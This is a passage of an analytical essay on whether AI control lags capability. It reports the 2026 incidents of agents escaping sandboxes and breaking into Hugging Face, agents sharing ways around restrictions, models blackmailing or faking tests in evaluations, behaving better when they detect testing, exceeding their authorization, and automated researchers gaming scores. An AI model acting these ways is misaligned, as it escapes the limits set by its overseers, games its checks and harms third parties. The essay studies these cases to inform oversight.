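OpenAI reported that, in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. That would mean the danger seen in the July break-in arises mostly in laboratory conditions. In the Trajectory Labs tests, however, one company's ordinary commercial safeguards were switched on and were not enough when a user gave an impossible order and insisted on it. The models, tasks and safeguards differed from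 those in OpenAI's experiments, so this result does not refute OpenAI's figure.

### Counting incidents in ordinary use

Laboratory tests record unusual situations in detail. To learn about ordinary use, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly. It found 698 incidents, or about one for every 260 transcripts. AllMind AI's *Misbehaving AIs could become capable of causing 'catastrophic harm', researchers warn* describes the incidents as AI "scheming", which usually means covertly working against what the user wants. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over five months, a rise the article dates to between October 2025 and March 2026. The count later levelled off, but the incidents became more severe.

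Like the counts of public incidents and Reddit complaints, the one-in-260 figure is not a rate for ordinary use. People share striking conversations, and few post the hundreds in which the model did as they asked. They may also leave out an earlier instruction that explains the model's behaviour, or invent the exchange. Other incidents go uncounted because people cannot post about an action they never noticed, and businesses rarely publish their own mishaps.

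The trend is hard to interpret for similar reasons. As a hypothetical example, if the number of people using agents doubled over the five months and each user became 50% more likely to post about a failure, the count would triple even if agents' behaviour didn't change. Changes in their behaviour would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.6 in the actual 4.9-fold rise. The later levelling off is also ambiguous. Agents may have improved, or users may have stopped posting about minor failures that no longer surprised them, which would also raise the average severity of the posted cases.

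Companies have much fuller records, but it is unclear what counts as one incident. ynet reports that OpenAI was investigating dozens of cases, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Both could be true, since the Hugging Face attack is one incident if one counts attacks and 700 if one counts attackers.

Companies also decide what to disclose. In mid-June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used a little-known German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers described the episode and inferred that OpenAI had intervened, because activity fell sharply a day after the company found out. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and said it is working on rules for when to disclose such cases, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*.

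Outsiders may be unable to tell who operates an AI agent, in which case they cannot ask the operator to correct or stop it. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported failed attempts to break into a Canadian and an American government website. The methods resembled some that it had earlier attributed to OpenAI, but it was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to the company, according to 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI said it was looking into the findings. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes another case, in which an agent was apparently searching historical newspapers and Transluce knows neither its model nor its operator.

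### The pauses

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the break-in, and of models derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It later said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

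Anthropic took similar steps. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, which the press took to mean it had stopped training them. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. The September incident and the summer ones may both have contributed.

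Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. It may not have been unusual in this, since every model tested in AuthorizationBench sometimes exceeded its authorization. The decision matters because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold over a problem that ordinary capability tests would not reveal.

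A pause improves control only if the company uses the time to fix something. After July, OpenAI began to rebuild its test environments so that a single failure would not let agents out, extend the monitoring of their reasoning, change its training, and handle incidents through a single process. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These checks take little effort and would have removed a common cause of the incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs, which involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be.

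OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the company to judge its own readiness. It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. Each pause applied only to the company that announced it. Less than a month after OpenAI's second pause, Trajectory Labs lost control of agents that it said ran on a Google model.

### Safety cases before training

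OpenAI has also proposed requiring a *safety case* before a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. AI companies have checked safety mainly when releasing a finished model. A check at that stage would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test, before any decision to release the research model.

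A safety case written before training has to rest on earlier models, the barriers around the training environment, and the operator's ability to notice trouble and stop the run, because nobody can yet observe how the finished model will behave. A safety case for ExploitGym would presumably have included the claim that the sandbox kept agents off the internet. A reviewer might have accepted that, because the flaw that let the agents out was unknown. To be useful, the case would also have had to cover who would notice if the sandbox failed and who had the authority to stop the test. Knight Capital omitted the same kind of question when it reviewed its controls.

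The safety case would also need revising as evidence arrived. By late May OpenAI had direct evidence that agents could get past the barrier. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to continue, that evidence might have stopped the tests six weeks before the attack. But someone would have had to notice that the evidence contradicted the safety case, which would otherwise have stayed on file and still seemed persuasive.

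Outsiders would need a way to check the company's argument. METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents to examine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from running their first commands on Hugging Face's machines to having administrative access across several of its systems.

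## Arguments for and against treating AI as another case

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to rebuild its test environments and extend its monitoring, much as the Western Railroad rewrote its rules after a collision. That makes AI look like another technology whose controls arrived late. But AI agents can act in ways a locomotive can't. In the British government's tests later that July, one invented people to vouch for it. Writers on AI disagree about whether the similarity or the difference matters more.

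### Control that catches up

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, and think people can control it by the same kinds of means as other technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model takes time to affect anything, because someone has to turn it into a product and people have to reorganise their work around it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, neither happens until the product is reliable. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let bad ones learn on busy roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, so the delay gives companies and regulators time to add controls.

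They also think engineers already know many suitable controls. A system can default to a safe state when it malfunctions, stop automatically when it passes a set limit, receive only the access its task requires, and make its actions reversible. They see little use in having a person approve every action, because that person either approves actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they write that controlling AI without first aligning it with human values "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

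*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) also treats control as something to design separately from a model's values. A program outside the model can block a forbidden action, while better training may only make the model less likely to take it. But the paper presents such controls as a research agenda and warns that a badly designed control layer can make a useful system brittle or hard to deploy. This suggests that building these controls is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor imply.

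A commercial version of the argument is that a model nobody can direct will sell poorly. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that businesses cannot rely on a system that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes ridiculous, because errors cost them too much. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, adds that technology companies already advertise their safety measures and that insurers could charge less to firms that adopt them. Self-driving cars offer some evidence. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped determine which companies succeeded, though four companies are too few to prove it.

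The incentive depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an agent saves a firm $10 each time it succeeds, and each failure costs $90. If the firm bears the whole cost, it gains from using the agent only when the success rate p satisfies

10p > 90(1 − p)

which means more than 90%. If $80 of the cost falls on strangers, the firm gains whenever the agent succeeds more than half the time. The two authors recognise this problem. They point out that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety while other people bore the cost, and they want regulation to fill the gap. Their optimism therefore depends partly on governments acting, as Parliament eventually did on railway brakes.

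One of their own examples shows that buyers do not always wait. Epic, an American medical records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had appeared accurate in internal tests. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. Hospitals had already adopted the tool when they learned that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Slow adoption of a technology does not mean that control over it is improving. Factory owners could switch off a dynamo from the first day, but electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their buildings and their work.

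The agents of 2026 are the best evidence against the view that people adopt a technology only once they can control it. People were already using agents for email, shopping and programming while every model in AuthorizationBench still exceeded its authority in some runs. The Hugging Face break-in poses a different problem for this view because it happened before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an insecure sandbox and a slow response to alarms are ordinary engineering faults with ordinary remedies. They could also point to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the kind of restraint they predicted.

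Such restraint may become harder. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, describes organisations that know they should take a system offline but won't, because their revenue or essential services depend on it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment will be enough.

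### Systems that can work against correction

Unlike a naval gun, which contains no model of its gunner, an AI model can predict what its supervisor will check and act differently as a result. This is the main reason to think AI may be harder to control than any earlier machine. Training also gives models abilities and habits that nobody specified, and a system pursuing a goal may have reason to prevent people from correcting it.

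The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this case most fully in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks current systems fall short on at least one of these. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that most technologies are controllable because of how they are built, whereas developers grow an AI system without understanding how it works inside. A company can train a better model without a matching gain in understanding, unlike an engineer, who has to understand more about flight to build a better aeroplane.

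The contrast between AI and older machines is weaker than it appears. Engine builders also used governors long before anyone could explain why some of them made engines unstable. Aguirre's example of a controllable machine is a toaster, a simple device that manufacturers have had a century to refine. He also cites ChatGPT's refusal to help with poisons as an early sign of lost control, because it disobeys users and would disobey an OpenAI employee too. But OpenAI intended the refusal, just as a bank intends its cash machine to refuse withdrawals above a set limit.

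The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has collected cases that do not fit this description so easily. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* includes these:

| System | What happened | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok | It called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks after xAI told it not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims | The instruction was probably part of the cause |
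| OpenAI's o1 | When a server in a hacking test failed to start, it broke into the program running the test and obtained the answer | The test software had a security flaw |
| Models from several companies | Some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets in an invented workplace | Researchers had left them no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goal |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It faked tests in programming work, and a user reported that it apologised and then cheated in less visible places | The repeated cheating comes from one user's account |

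MIRI sometimes claims more than these cases support. It describes AI systems as willing to kill their operators, based on an artificial scenario in which most models took steps that would have led to an executive's death. This result is a good reason not to put such a model in charge of anyone's safety, but it doesn't show how often a model would act this way when it had other choices.

The most important item on MIRI's list is a 2025 finding that models could sometimes tell when they were being tested, and then behaved well enough to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. An unstable engine speeds up and slows down whether or not an engineer is watching. If a model behaves better under observation, its operator can lose the ability to detect the faults that need correcting.

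In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a machine might resist correction even if it has no instinct for survival. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. Let U be the value to the owner of an action the machine is considering. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is E[U]. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner permits only actions that help, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower.

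Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and asking the owner first has an expected value of 6. But if the machine is certain that the action is worth 10, asking gains nothing. If the owner refuses good proposals one time in ten, asking reduces the expected value from 10 to 9. A confident machine may therefore have a reason to bypass its owner even when its goal is to help.

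The mathematics does not show that training will produce such a machine, and the strongest version of the argument concerns systems that do not yet exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a system would need both the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it. That propensity could come from a person who deliberately instructs the system to escape control. The agents in the 2026 incidents got round restrictions and hid some of what they had done, but as far as investigators could tell, they were trying to complete tasks or pass tests. Nobody has shown that they had a goal of staying switched on. Still, if people wait for a conclusive example, it may come from a system they can no longer correct, which would be an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma.

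Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Aguirre expects competition to reduce human approval to clicking "yes, go ahead". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that operators should limit what an AI system has the power to do, however capable it becomes. Aguirre replies that a chief executive cannot keep those limits without falling behind rivals that let AI make faster and better decisions. The evidence so far is mixed. Human review became less common at the software company that doubled its output of code, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

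### AI systems that build the controls

Watt's governor was a machine that controlled another machine faster than any attendant could. AI systems might similarly find ways to control AI.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had tests, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, revealing private information, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them small open models to retrain.

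For each kind of behaviour, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model had to approve the code before the researcher could train the small model, which took about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the result on three to five sets of questions and shared the scores with the other researchers. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model, using the test questions, and clearly reducing the small model's general ability.

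The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60 to 80 out of 100 therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 scores zero overall, although its ordinary average is 0.33, so doing well on some tests can't make up for ignoring another.

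The best methods also improved results for all ten kinds of behaviour on another test the automated researchers had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over in this way.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. In all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would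 be about five points too high on average.

The participants also may not have been the strongest people in the field. The study is stronger evidence that AI can search through many possible remedies than that it has better ideas than human experts. Giving automated researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

A further experiment came closer to how a company might use them. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained model that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on that same audit.

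All of these results depend on a trustworthy test, so someone must still check the test itself. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by an automated researcher. In most of these, it resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a banned method. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating. Any kind of cheating it failed to recognise would be missing from the count.

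*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI system cheats. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and AI systems may make systematic errors that neither people nor other systems detect. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly for this reason, so their success does not answer the objection.

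Slow experiments could also become a problem. An experiment that takes 30 minutes allows hundreds of attempts, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each experiment took two days, the five automated researchers could finish only five experiments in the time they were given. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, since feedback on capability is easier to get.

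The governor had the advantage of being much simpler than the engine, and anyone could check its work by counting the turns of the wheel. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable systems could similarly oversee more capable AI. That may work for enforcing a spending limit, but it is unlikely to be enough for judging a new theory of alignment.

### Cases that nobody wrote down

All these arguments use history, and the historical pattern may be an illusion created by which technologies people study. People write about naval gunnery and night bombing partly because so many shells and bombs missed, but few study control of the treadle sewing machine, which is easy to control because it stops soon after the operator stops pedaling.

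Bias in which cases writers record can make lagging control look more common than it is. Suppose control lagged behind 20 of 100 technologies, and writers recorded 16 of those 20 but only eight of the other 80. Two-thirds of the recorded cases would show a lag, although the true figure would be one-fifth. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a complete list of technologies from which to calculate the real ones.

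*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gathers historical analogies for the dangers of AI, including the tendency of a better-organised newcomer to reshape a place to suit itself. Such examples can explain how a danger might work but not how likely it is, because the writer chose them for their resemblance to the danger.

The Wrights and the builders of the first reactor show that control can come before power, and MacKenzie's history of missile guidance shows that neither power nor accuracy grows by itself. But adding a few such cases does not make the sample fair, because they are hand-picked too.

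The bias can also work in the other direction. Inventors may abandon a machine that nobody learns to control, and later writers may forget it. Histories of successful technologies therefore make it look as though control always catches up. The bias weakens the optimists' examples of electricity and the internet as much as the pessimists' example of bombers.

*AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong essay, raises a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Even with a perfect record of the past, people would still have to decide which technologies AI resembles. A model that drafts letters might resemble a word processor, but an agent that can rewrite its own records has no obvious predecessor.

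The best reply to doubts about the historical record is that history isn't needed to show that a gap exists now, because AuthorizationBench and the study of medical advice measured AI systems directly. The record matters more for predicting how long the gap will last, and for that purpose the doubts are justified.

### Whether the gap is growing

A gap that exists now may be shrinking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this over time. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and compared gains in reliability with gains in accuracy.

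The models attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random.

Repeating a task shows something that average accuracy hides. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the study's measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Here are two invented agents that each attempt ten tasks:

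| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Always succeeds at eight tasks, always fails at two | Succeeds four times out of five at every task |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A user can learn which two tasks to keep from Agent A, but has to check everything Agent B does.

Overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability made moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. The changes varied a good deal between different aspects of reliability:

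| Aspect | Result in recent models |
|---|---|
| Getting the same outcome on repeated attempts | Still low, with little improvement |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Coping with tool failures and changed formats | Most models, old and new, did nearly as well as under normal conditions |
| Stating a confidence that matches the success rate | Clearly better |
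| Telling successes from failures | Better in customer service, but no better or worse on general tasks |
| Obeying the rules in customer service | Far fewer violations |

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they could find more ways to attempt the same task. This inconsistency is a problem for users who need predictable results.

But the overall score leaves out rule violations, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. It therefore omits one of the results most relevant to control, on which recent models improved markedly. The score also had limited room to rise, because handling of tool failures and changed formats accounts for two-ninths of it, and most models were already close to the maximum on both.

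The study does not establish that the steerability gap is growing. Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so a 30-point rise in one and a five-point rise in the other do not mean that the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers did not measure the best results each model could produce or the results ordinary users got. They used only one program to run the agents on each set of tasks, and they had another AI model judge the violations. Errors in the tests can also look like faults in the agents. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original customer service tasks, and removing them made most agents look more predictable.

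Answering the question properly would require repeating the same measurements on each new generation of models. For every task, experts would first find the best result the model could produce, using as much time and skill as necessary. Comparable groups of ordinary users would then try to get the same result, as in the study that asked people to copy pictures a model had made. Some tasks should stay the same so that researchers can compare years, and others should be new and secret in case developers train models on the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting the same agent over time, because the databases and software around it change even when the model does not.

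The tests would also have to be much larger. Suppose agents exceed their authorization in 19% of runs, and the rate falls to 16% with the next model. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 2,500 independent runs of each model. AuthorizationBench ran each configuration 286 times, which is enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points.

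Researchers would also have to record how much people use agents. If the rate of overstepping halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, unauthorised actions will increase fivefold.
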